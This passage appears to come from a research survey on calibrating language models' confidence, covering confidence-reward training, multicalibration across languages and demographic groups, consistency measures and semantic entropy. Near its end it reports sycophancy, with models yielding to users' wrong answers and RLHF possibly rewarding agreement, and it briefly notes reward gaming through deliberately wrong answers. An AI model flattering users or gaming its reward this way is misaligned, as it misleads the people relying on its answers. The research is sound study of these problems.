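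Ni and colleagues found a larger difference on factual questions than on mathematics. ECE on the factual questions was 0.104 for the better-calibrated version of CoCal, 0.176 for the companion trained afterward, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO.

CoCal requires access to activations, so only the developer or a user of an open model can apply it. It also doesn't change what the model writes. A product that uses CoCal would have to display the companion's number, because the model might still write that it is 99% sure.

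### Whether RLCR costs accuracy

Ni and colleagues report that RLCR was 9.9 points less accurate than the model behind CoCal, and DCPO 5.0 points. Part of this gap comes from asking for a confidence at all. The same GRPO model was right 63.8% of the time when it only had to answer and 60.2% when it also had to state a confidence. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training when both models state a confidence:

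| Study | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues | Mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Ni and colleagues | Mathematics | 60.2% → 53.9% | 0.34 → 0.11 |

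Every study found a large fall in ECE, but only one found a large loss of accuracy. The last three studies all trained Qwen3-8B on the DeepScaleR problems, so the model and data can't explain the disagreement, but small test sets might. In Ni and colleagues' results, RLCR lost no accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and the whole loss came from four competition sets with 145 problems in total. Ma, Wen and colleagues highlight a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, which is about two of its 30 problems. RLCR may also reduce accuracy more on hard problems. A large loss of accuracy looks avoidable, but a developer should check for one.

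### From checkable answers to open conversation

None of these seven studies includes an RLHF arm. They compare confidence rewards with correctness rewards, SFT or separate predictors. Wu and colleagues' PPO baseline is not RLHF because it rewards correctness. Yaldiz and colleagues chose automatic checks over preferences because the checks give a stronger training signal. Some starting models had already been post-trained, but no study varied whether that training included RLHF. The closest evidence comes from Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C, which kept a preference-based reward model.

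The models have only 2 to 14 billion parameters, and transfer is incomplete even between kinds of questions with short, checkable answers. RLCR's ECE was two to three times as high on unfamiliar topics as on mathematics in the studies by Damani, Wang and Ni and their colleagues. Conversation differs from the training data much more than those topics do.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a calibration penalty needs known correct answers, which open-ended generation usually lacks, and suggests using agreement between samples or between models instead. But models often agree on a misconception. Human approval is also a poor substitute, because the reward would then measure approval rather than accuracy. If labelers approve of 80% of a model's replies on some topic and only 60% are accurate, a Brier reward based on approval would teach the model to state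 80% confidence.

Leng and colleagues found that reward models often prefer confident responses, so RLHF could also make a model's confidence less accurate. Suppose this preference adds $bq$ to the RLCR reward. The best confidence is then $p + b/2$ instead of $p$, so with $b = 0.2$ the model learns to overstate every confidence by 10 points, up to the limit of 100%. A larger Brier weight would reduce this bias but could let the model earn more reward by giving deliberately wrong answers. A developer could instead reward confidence only on questions with known answers and mix these into RLHF, but would then have to rely on the calibration carrying over to the rest of the conversation.

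Long replies are harder to reward because they can contain both correct and incorrect claims. *SAVOR* (2026) gives partial credit for open answers about images, using automatic measures of how much the model made up. Wu and colleagues had their model state a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, although the reward used only the final answer. At first they multiplied the steps' confidences. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, which may be reasonable for a wrong solution as a whole, but 80% is far too high for its individual steps. Taking the lowest confidence worked better. With GPT-5 judging the steps, AUROC rose from 0.617 before training to 0.788, and the smoothed ECE fell from 0.456 to 0.258. The method still needs a final answer that a program can check, which a reply about a medical symptom or a legal dispute rarely has.

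## Testing whether calibration holds for every group

A model's confidence scores are fair if they are equally reliable for every group. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, that should hold in both Swahili and English, across dialects, in biographies of both women and men, and in both law and history. A calibration measure that pools all groups can't show this, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another.

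### Why one correction can't fix two groups

The model in the earlier example always reports 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili. Its pooled ECE is 0, but its ECE within each language is 0.1.

Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in its answers in both English and Swahili, but 90% of the English answers and 70% of the Swahili answers are correct. A correction that uses only the score must give both languages the same new confidence. The two errors add up to 20 points for any value between 70% and 90%, and to more outside that range, so the average error is always at least 10 points. For example, a temperature of 0.63 turns 80% into 90%, which is exact for English but leaves Swahili overconfident by 20 points. Platt scaling and isotonic regression have the same limit.

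A correction that also accounts for language can report 90% confidence for English and 70% for Swahili. This removes the calibration error in both and lowers the pooled Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. It also raises the pooled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.66, which no increasing curve fitted to the score alone could do. Within each language, though, right and wrong answers still have the same confidence.

A developer can fit one curve per group if no question belongs to more than one group. But groups often overlap. A question can be both in Swahili and about medicine, and the separate Swahili and medicine curves would give it two different confidences.

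### Multicalibration and its algorithm

Multicalibration is calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed it as a protection against discrimination. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. In their version, every group $g$ must satisfy

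$$\sum_{p} \frac{n_{p,g}}{n_g}\,(p-\bar y_{p,g})^2 \;<\; \frac{\alpha}{n_g/n}$$

where $n_g$ of the $n$ answers belong to the group, $n_{p,g}$ of those have confidence $p$, $\bar y_{p,g}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\alpha$ is a tolerance. The limit is looser for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group with half the answers can be off by about 4 points at every confidence level, while a group with 1% of the answers can be off by more than 30. A model can therefore pass the test and still be badly miscalibrated for a minority, so a tester should report the error of each group.

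The basic algorithm corrects one error at a time:

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as whole percentages.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, square the gap between confidence and accuracy and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and change the confidence of its answers to their accuracy.
4. Repeat until every group is within the limit.

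Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 400 answers, 100 in each column below, and the groups are English, Swahili, medicine and history.

| | English medicine | English history | Swahili medicine | Swahili history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| Confidence at the start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After correcting Swahili | 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| After correcting history at 80% | 80% | 96% | 68% | 68% |
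| After correcting medicine at 68% | 80% | 96% | 60% | 68% |
| After correcting history at 68% | 80% | 96% | 60% | 76% |

Swahili comes first because it has the largest weighted gap, with 68% of its 200 answers right. That correction separates the two languages, so the next correction, for history answers still at 80%, affects only English. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score by the amount calculated in step 2. The process must end because the Brier score can't fall below zero.

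With real data, the algorithm can correct tiny sets of answers and fit their noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct larger sets, such as all answers in a group at or below a confidence level. They fit a curve, rather than a constant, to each set and stop when the error on separate validation data no longer falls.

### Groups defined by topic or reasoning

Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems. They form groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics.

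On MMLU, most of the benefit came from ordinary calibration, which ignores the groups. Averaged over four open models, the Brier score was 0.305 without correction and 0.228 with a Platt-like curve of this kind. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than the curve, at 0.252, and the improved version did slightly better, at 0.225. The improved version also had a lower squared calibration error than the curve on all 16 MMLU topics, but usually by little. For law, the error fell from 0.126 to 0.0096 with the curve and 0.0085 with multicalibration.

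Calibrating by topic can still leave errors that cancel out within a topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) also grouped Qwen3-8B's answers by features of the reasoning it wrote before answering, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model identified these features by answering questions about the reasoning.

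For example, after calibration by topic, confidence looked reliable for computer security questions in the 70% to 80% confidence range, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning covered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both subgroups. The subgroups are small, with about 34 and 53 answers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

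Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on all four datasets:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The fall was between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with topics alone. Calibration error within topics stayed about the same, so the gain probably came from separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction needs graded answers that resemble those it will be used on, and the main experiments cover only one model with 8 billion parameters.

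Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that need reliable confidence for their own sake, such as medical questions, from groups that only help improve the prediction. Fairness concerns the first kind, and a tester has to choose those groups before seeing which answers are right. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that almost any imperfect predictor fails on some group, because a tester can always define a group as the predictor's wrong answers.

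Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too. For simple neural networks on tables, multicalibration did not improve calibration in the worst group. It helped more with poorly calibrated models and with large image and language models, but Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well. It makes sense to try an ordinary correction first and check the error in each group before using multicalibration.

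### Famous and obscure people

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 people. A language model divided the biographies into individual claims and checked whether each was true. Liu and Wu measured calibration for 77 overlapping groups, based on attributes such as sex, nationality and how much information Wikidata, a public database, has about the person.

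For Llama, confidence in a claim was based on how often the claim recurred in other biographies the model wrote about the same person. After Platt scaling, the squared calibration error was 0.00022 over all claims but 0.0579 in the worst group. These figures correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points. Adding a separate shift for each group to the Platt curve lowered the worst group's error to 0.0063, or about 8 points. It also lowered the overall Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143, so improving the groups with larger errors did not make predictions worse for everyone else.

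Calibration was worst for people from Europe or the Middle East with little information in Wikidata. For both models, the five groups that gained most from the group shifts all consisted of people with little information in Wikidata. Models have probably seen less text about these people in training. In this test, how well known a person was seems to have mattered more than sex or nationality alone. The test grouped the people described in the biographies, so the results don't show whether confidence is equally reliable for different users.

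### Gender-ECE

*The Confidence Trap* introduces Gender-ECE, a measure of calibration for male and female pronouns. Its main experiments test six open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets of sentences about people in various occupations. The confidence is the model's probability for the pronoun, such as "him" in "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him". An answer counts as right if it matches the pronoun that human annotators judged to fit the stereotype.

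Gender-ECE is the average of two ECEs, one for sentences where the model favors the male pronoun and one for sentences where it favors the female pronoun:

$$\text{Gender-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{ECE}_{\text{male}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{female}})$$

The table gives results for one dataset, GenderLex. The last two columns divide the sentences by the annotators' choice instead of the model's.

| Model | Gender-ECE | Model favors male | Model favors female | Annotators chose male | Annotators chose female |
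|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.396 | 0.333 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.267 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.056 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.107 | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.426 | 0.416 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.149 | 0.081 | 0.217 | 0.505 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.303 | 0.469 |

Gender-ECE is an average, so it can hide the difference between pronouns that it was meant to reveal. Llama and Qwen have nearly the same Gender-ECE, but Llama's errors for the two pronouns are almost equal, while Qwen's differ by 11 points. Reporting the two ECEs separately, or the difference between them, is more informative.

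*The Confidence Trap* concludes that most of the models are less reliable for female pronouns, based on grouping sentences by the pronoun annotators chose. On another dataset, WinoBias, this grouping gives a higher error for female pronouns in all six models. But the annotators' choice also determines whether an answer is right, so grouping by it can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives "him" 70% in every sentence and annotators choose "him" in 70% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is always right on the sentences labelled male, for an ECE of 0.3, and always wrong on those labelled female, for an ECE of 0.7. Gemma's ECEs of 0.056 for male pronouns and 0.901 for female pronouns are roughly what we would expect from a model that almost always favors "him" with high confidence.

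Splitting by the model's own choice avoids this problem. Across the three datasets, the error is then higher for female pronouns in 10 of 18 cases, which is no clear pattern. A low error on this task is not evidence of fairness, because the task counts the stereotypical answer as correct. A model that gave both pronouns about 50% in every sentence would look underconfident if its slight preferences matched the stereotype 70% of the time.

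### Languages and dialects

Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 MMLU questions that professionals translated into each language. Averaged over seven open models, the ECE of token probabilities was 0.19 higher in the African languages, and AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English.

Part of this difference may be due to difficulty, since the models were only half as accurate in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared, and ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages than in English. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the AUROC difference remained (0.157 of 0.216), but accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models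 are worse at judging their answers in those languages or the questions are harder for them. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw difference and one adjusted for difficulty.

Larger models did not close the gap between English and the African languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty.

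Differences between European languages look much smaller. *Zuse* (2026), the developers' own report on a family of models for these languages, uses parallel questions in 26 languages. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, hardly more than the 1.4 points expected from sampling alone. Calibration differed more between tasks, so the developers recommend recalibration more strongly for a new task than for a new language. That advice probably doesn't extend to languages with much less training text.

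There is less evidence on dialects. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested the prediction that a model called Jev would be worse calibrated on an Indian English task than on similar tasks. Jev's calibration error on the dialect task was 0.063, the lowest of 22 models, compared with its median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. This is encouraging for Jev, but the next best model had an error of 0.181 on the dialect task. The tasks differed in more than dialect, and the dialect task had only 266 items. A better test would put the same questions in Indian English and another dialect.

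### Equal calibration and equal error rates

Correcting each language separately can equalize calibration without serving all speakers equally well. In Grimbly's experiment, Platt scaling for each language lowered average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But a model that declined uncertain questions to keep its error rate at or below its English level could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions in those languages.

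This kind of conflict is unavoidable when accuracy differs between groups. Suppose a service shows answers with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a human. It generates 400 answers in English and 400 in Swahili, each with either 90% or 50% confidence, and both levels are perfectly calibrated in both languages. In English, 300 answers have 90% confidence, while in Swahili only 100 do.

| | English | Swahili |
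|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 80% | 60% |
| Errors among the answers shown | 10% | 10% |
| Right answers held back | 50 of 320 (16%) | 150 of 240 (63%) |
| Wrong answers shown | 30 of 80 (38%) | 10 of 160 (6%) |

Answers given 90% confidence are right equally often in English and Swahili, yet Swahili speakers have to wait for a human on most of the questions the model answers correctly. English speakers see a much larger share of the model's wrong answers than Swahili speakers do.

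Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that such differences can disappear only in special cases. Their proof concerns average scores. For a group with accuracy $a$, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ again be the average confidence on right and wrong answers. If the group is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so

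$$a\mu_1 + (1-a)\mu_0 = a, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_1} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the same in two groups, the left side is the same, so the accuracy must be too. The only exception is a model that gives every right answer 100% and every wrong answer 0%.

Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no decisions in a 2017 paper on predicting reoffending. In the example, if $v$ is the share of shown answers that are right,

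$$\text{share of wrong answers shown} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\text{share of right answers shown}$$

If two groups have the same $v$ but different accuracy, and the service shows the same share of each group's right answers, then it must show different shares of their wrong answers, unless it shows no wrong answers.

A tester therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters. If people read the confidence and decide for themselves, calibration within groups is the natural choice, because a confidence of 90% should mean the same to everyone. If a threshold decides who gets an answer, the tester should also compare how many correct answers are withheld from each group. A service could withhold fewer by using a lower threshold for Swahili, but the answers it shows in Swahili would then be less reliable than those in English. Making the model more accurate in Swahili would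 reduce this trade-off.

Similar confidence across groups does not guarantee similar error rates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate speech classifiers. The models' average confidence when they were wrong did not differ systematically by the group the speech targeted, but they missed more abuse aimed at women. A confidence threshold did not solve this, because the missed cases did not stand out as uncertain.

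### Before and after RLHF

No published study appears to compare calibration by language, dialect or demographic group before and after RLHF or DPO. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed ECE little in a model already trained with SFT, but their result is pooled. Confidence could have become too high in one group and too low in another without changing the pooled ECE.

The closest evidence concerns SFT. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on general instruction data and tested them on translated MMLU questions. The table gives averages over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, and all its SFT figures are for models fine-tuned on the OpenHermes dataset.

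| Model | Accuracy, base → SFT | ECE, base → SFT | ECE, SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.032 |

Confidence rose even in languages missing from the training data, such as Yoruba, where accuracy stayed the same. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to words other than the one in the example, prevented most of the damage without any examples in those languages. On a second benchmark with 29 languages, however, ordinary SFT slightly improved Mistral's ECE, from 0.150 to 0.132. The averages don't show whether calibration became less equal between languages.

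Researchers could measure the effect of preference training by comparing each language's calibration error in the SFT and DPO versions of *Tulu 3* or *Olmo 3*. They would need to use the same questions in every language, and the same prompt and confidence signal at both stages. This comparison would not test RLHF with a reward model, which neither family used between those stages.

### Unequal calibration and biased content

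Fairness studies of preference training often measure what a model writes rather than how reliable its confidence is. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained separate DPO models on feedback from different demographic groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score their replies for toxicity and emotional awareness. These scores can show whose preferences the training reflects, but not whether 80% confidence is equally reliable for each group. A model could write equally polite replies to everyone and still be overconfident in one language.

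Some measures combine confidence and bias without testing calibration. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) describes two models that make the same gender-stereotyped mistake about whether a pronoun refers to a doctor or a nurse. The two models get equal scores on ordinary fairness measures, but the model that makes the mistake with more confidence gets a higher bias score on the paper's measure. Testing calibration would require comparing each model's confidence with how often it is right at that confidence.

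Better calibration can accompany more biased content. *The Confidence Trap* applied beta calibration, a method related to Platt scaling, to the pronoun probabilities on WinoBias. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.067, while the share of its choices that matched the stereotype rose from 65.8% to 74.9%.

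## Testing whether answers and confidence stay consistent

A model can be calibrated in every language and on every topic and still give different answers, or different confidence, to two people who ask the same thing in different words. "Consistency" is used for several properties of a model, and each needs its own test:

| Property | What stays the same | What changes | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|
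| Answer consistency | The meaning of the question | The sample or the wording | Share of answer pairs that agree |
| Confidence consistency | The question and the answer | The wording of the prompt | Standard deviation of the confidence |
| Signal agreement | The question, answer and prompt | The confidence signal | Average gap between token-probability and verbalized confidence |

To test answer consistency, an evaluator asks a question $n$ times, or in $n$ wordings, and sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. If group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, the share of pairs that agree is

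$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and says Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The share of answer pairs that match is (42 + 2 + 0) / 90 = 0.49. The evaluator should sample at the temperature that users get. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same answer whenever the prompt is identical, so only rewording the prompt can reveal that the answer is fragile.

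Tests of confidence consistency have to hold the answer fixed, because confidence can reasonably change when the answer does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) take the prompts that led to equivalent answers, compute the standard deviation of the confidence, average it over questions and subtract the average from 1. If three wordings of a prompt give 90%, 80% and 70%, the standard deviation is 8.2 points and the score for that question is 0.918. They use the same calculation for different wordings of one answer to a single prompt.

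To measure signal agreement, the evaluator records the token-probability confidence and the verbalized confidence for each answer, then averages the absolute differences. An answer with 60% token-probability confidence and 90% verbalized confidence has a gap of 30 points. The result depends on which prompt precedes the answer when the evaluator reads the token probabilities. Kim and Kang found that this prompt changes both the level of the probabilities and how they rank the answers. The probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

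Suppose the model outputs the wrong answer, Sydney, all ten times, with 95% confidence by both signals. Every pair of answers agrees, the confidence never varies, and the gap between the signals is zero, so the model is fully consistent by all three measures. Yet its accuracy is 0% and its Brier score is 0.9025. The three measures are easy to compute because they don't require the right answer, but for the same reason they cannot replace a calibration test.

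### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence score can also be too consistent across different answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions, with ten answers each and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. One simulated method used each question's success rate as its confidence in every answer to that question, right or wrong. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC is high because the method separates easy questions from hard ones, but its scores do not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

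To detect this, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is how much more a method's confidence differs between a model's most and least common answers than among versions of the most common one. The simulated method has a sensitivity of zero. When the researchers tested ten real methods on 11 language models, most methods kept their confidence steady across prompts and wordings, but they struggled to distinguish answers with different meanings.

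Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. For example, a model that has narrowed a question to two equally likely answers should give each of them 50%. The measure also doesn't account for which answer gets more confidence, so a method that gave the wrong answer much higher confidence than the right one would score well. It is best read alongside AUROC, preferably computed among different answers to the same question.

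### Agreement among samples as a confidence signal

Many methods turn answer consistency into a confidence score. The simplest is self-consistency, used here to mean the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, which is 70% in the Canberra example. For free text, the evaluator first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Otherwise, a model that alternates between "Washington" and "George Washington" will look unsure.

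Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the other answers. If $p_k$ is the share of samples in meaning group $k$, it is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if a classifier judged that each implied the other. Semantic entropy, computed over these groups, is 0 when all the samples agree, 0.80 for the Canberra example, and 2.30 when ten samples give ten different answers. Self-consistency is 50% both when ten samples split evenly between two answers and when five agree and the other five each give a different answer, but semantic entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. A developer can compute AUROC directly from semantic entropy, but has to fit a curve to convert it to a probability before computing ECE, because it can exceed 1.

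Both signals require several responses per question, and neither detects the error when the model always answers Sydney. Self-consistency assigns that answer 100% confidence and the semantic entropy is zero, the same values as if all ten responses had been Canberra, the correct answer.

Comparing answers from different models might catch an error that one model keeps repeating, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) trained a small auxiliary model to estimate confidence from a question and several language models' answers to it. When trained with an ordinary logarithmic loss, this auxiliary model beat the existing methods most often. But the best version overall used only one model's answer and a loss that puts more weight on badly predicted examples.

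### Repeated errors in chat models

Post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so its samples should agree more often whether or not they are right. Huang and colleagues tested this on the confident errors from their comparison of base and chat models by drawing ten more responses to each question at a temperature of 0.7. In the chat models, 68.4% of the confident errors were "rigid", meaning that repeated samples reproduced the same false answer. The paper later describes rigid errors as verified over at least five samples, so the figure may not mean that all ten responses matched.

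Some of the repetition follows from the setup. The errors already had a token-probability confidence of at least 95%, and the researchers set top-p to 0.9, which limits sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If every token of an answer has a probability of at least 90%, no other token can be sampled, so the model must repeat the answer.

The effect on semantic entropy is more striking. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.78 in the base models but 0.51, close to chance, in the chat models. The top-p setting may explain part of this drop too, because it removes unlikely answers that would show any remaining uncertainty. The chat models were finished releases, so the drop reflects all of their post-training, not just RLHF.

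Voting among samples hardly reduced confident errors, since it cannot remove a wrong answer that wins the vote. On 4,422 questions, Llama-3-8B's chat version made 324 confident errors. Taking the majority answer from ten samples reduced them to 302, while keeping 97.4% of the correct answers.

Agreement works much better on some other tasks, such as the mathematics problems that Ni and colleagues tested. The kind of mistake probably explains some of the difference. A slip in a long calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, while a model that has learned the wrong birthplace for someone gives the same wrong town each time. Before relying on agreement, a developer should test it on the kind of question the product will handle.

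### What models learn from training on their own accuracy

Training a model to predict whether it will be right might help with repeated errors, since the training data can include them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each of ten open models to predict its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories not in the training set.

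For each question, they defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They defined output consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. A model that gives all four options 25% has a consistency of 0. One that gives a wrong option 97% and each of the others 1% has a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of only 0.01. A score that tracks consistency will badly overrate this answer.

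Training greatly improved the models' confidence estimates. After training, confidence read from the models' internal activations had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' verbalized confidence. But the trained estimates often followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option and its true accuracy was close to zero.

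On arithmetic the order reversed, and the correlation was higher for accuracy (0.99) than for consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to how much the test questions differed from the training data. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test questions came from new specialties. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine.

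Arithmetic was the only subject in which confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency, so the subject could be part of the explanation. To check, the researchers measured how much each of 38,581 test questions differed in meaning from the training questions. The more a question differed, the closer confidence came to consistency. The correlation was 0.49, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The experiments also cover only small models that answered without written reasoning.

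Consistency is still a useful signal on unfamiliar questions, because the answers a competent model gives consistently are usually right. But a developer who trains confidence on one subject and sees good results there may assume, without checking, that the model can also recognize its consistent mistakes in other subjects. To test this directly, the developer can take questions from a new subject that the model always gets wrong in the same way and check whether its confidence in those answers is low.

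### Prompt style and attribution

The prompt can change which confidence method looks best. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions, using four prompt styles: a plain question, a question with worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for verbalized confidence. No method was best across all models, datasets and prompts. Prompts with worked examples produced the most wins, and verbalized confidence won least often.

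The count of wins is somewhat unfair to verbalized confidence, which could compete under only one of the four styles, but it still performed worst at every level of accuracy. The models also generated new answers under each prompt, so a change in calibration may come from different answers rather than from different confidence in the same answer. The study shows that a comparison made with one prompt may not hold with another, but it does not measure confidence consistency, which requires keeping the answer fixed, as in Kim and Kang's experiments.

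Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also kept the answer fixed. They placed it either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's turn, and then asked how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was on MMLU when the answer appeared as the model's own:

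| Confidence signal | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgment, or P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Verbalized percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbalized phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. For the verbalized percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on grade-school math, TruthfulQA, and MMLU questions without listed options.

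The researchers asked about each of the four options in every MMLU question. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the signal, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

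Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the open models' average ECE by 0.098 to 0.261. It needs no training or labels, so it is worth trying. However, three of every four answers in this test were wrong by design, and anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence on every answer will reduce ECE, so a developer should also check whether AUROC improves. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so this slight difference in wording, rather than the speaker's role, may explain part of the effect.

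Models can favor their own answers even when the prompt does not say who wrote them. On questions a model had got wrong, Kim and Kang found that it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The dataset's correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one. Both differences are much smaller than the 16 to 27 points in the table, so who appears to have given an answer can affect confidence more than whether the answer is right.

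### Yielding to a user's view

A model could have lower confidence in a user's answer and still give in when the user insists on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note the contrast between this lower confidence and sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to go along with what a user believes. But in their test, the user's turn only contained an answer, and the user did not argue for it or object to anything the model had said.

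*Who Flips?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave seven models an argument against their answer, either without naming a source or telling the model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven models changed their answers more often when told the argument was their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This fits the extra confidence that models place in their own answers. Neither experiment compares a model before and after RLHF, so neither shows whether RLHF makes models more likely to give in.

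The RLHF objective shows how training could make a model give in to a user who is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% probability and a wrong one 20%, and the user says the wrong one is correct. If labelers tend to prefer agreement, the reward model might give the wrong answer an extra 0.2 of reward. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum would multiply the wrong answer's odds by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and the right answer's probability would fall to 35%. If labelers instead check the facts and prefer a polite correction, the same training would make the model firmer.

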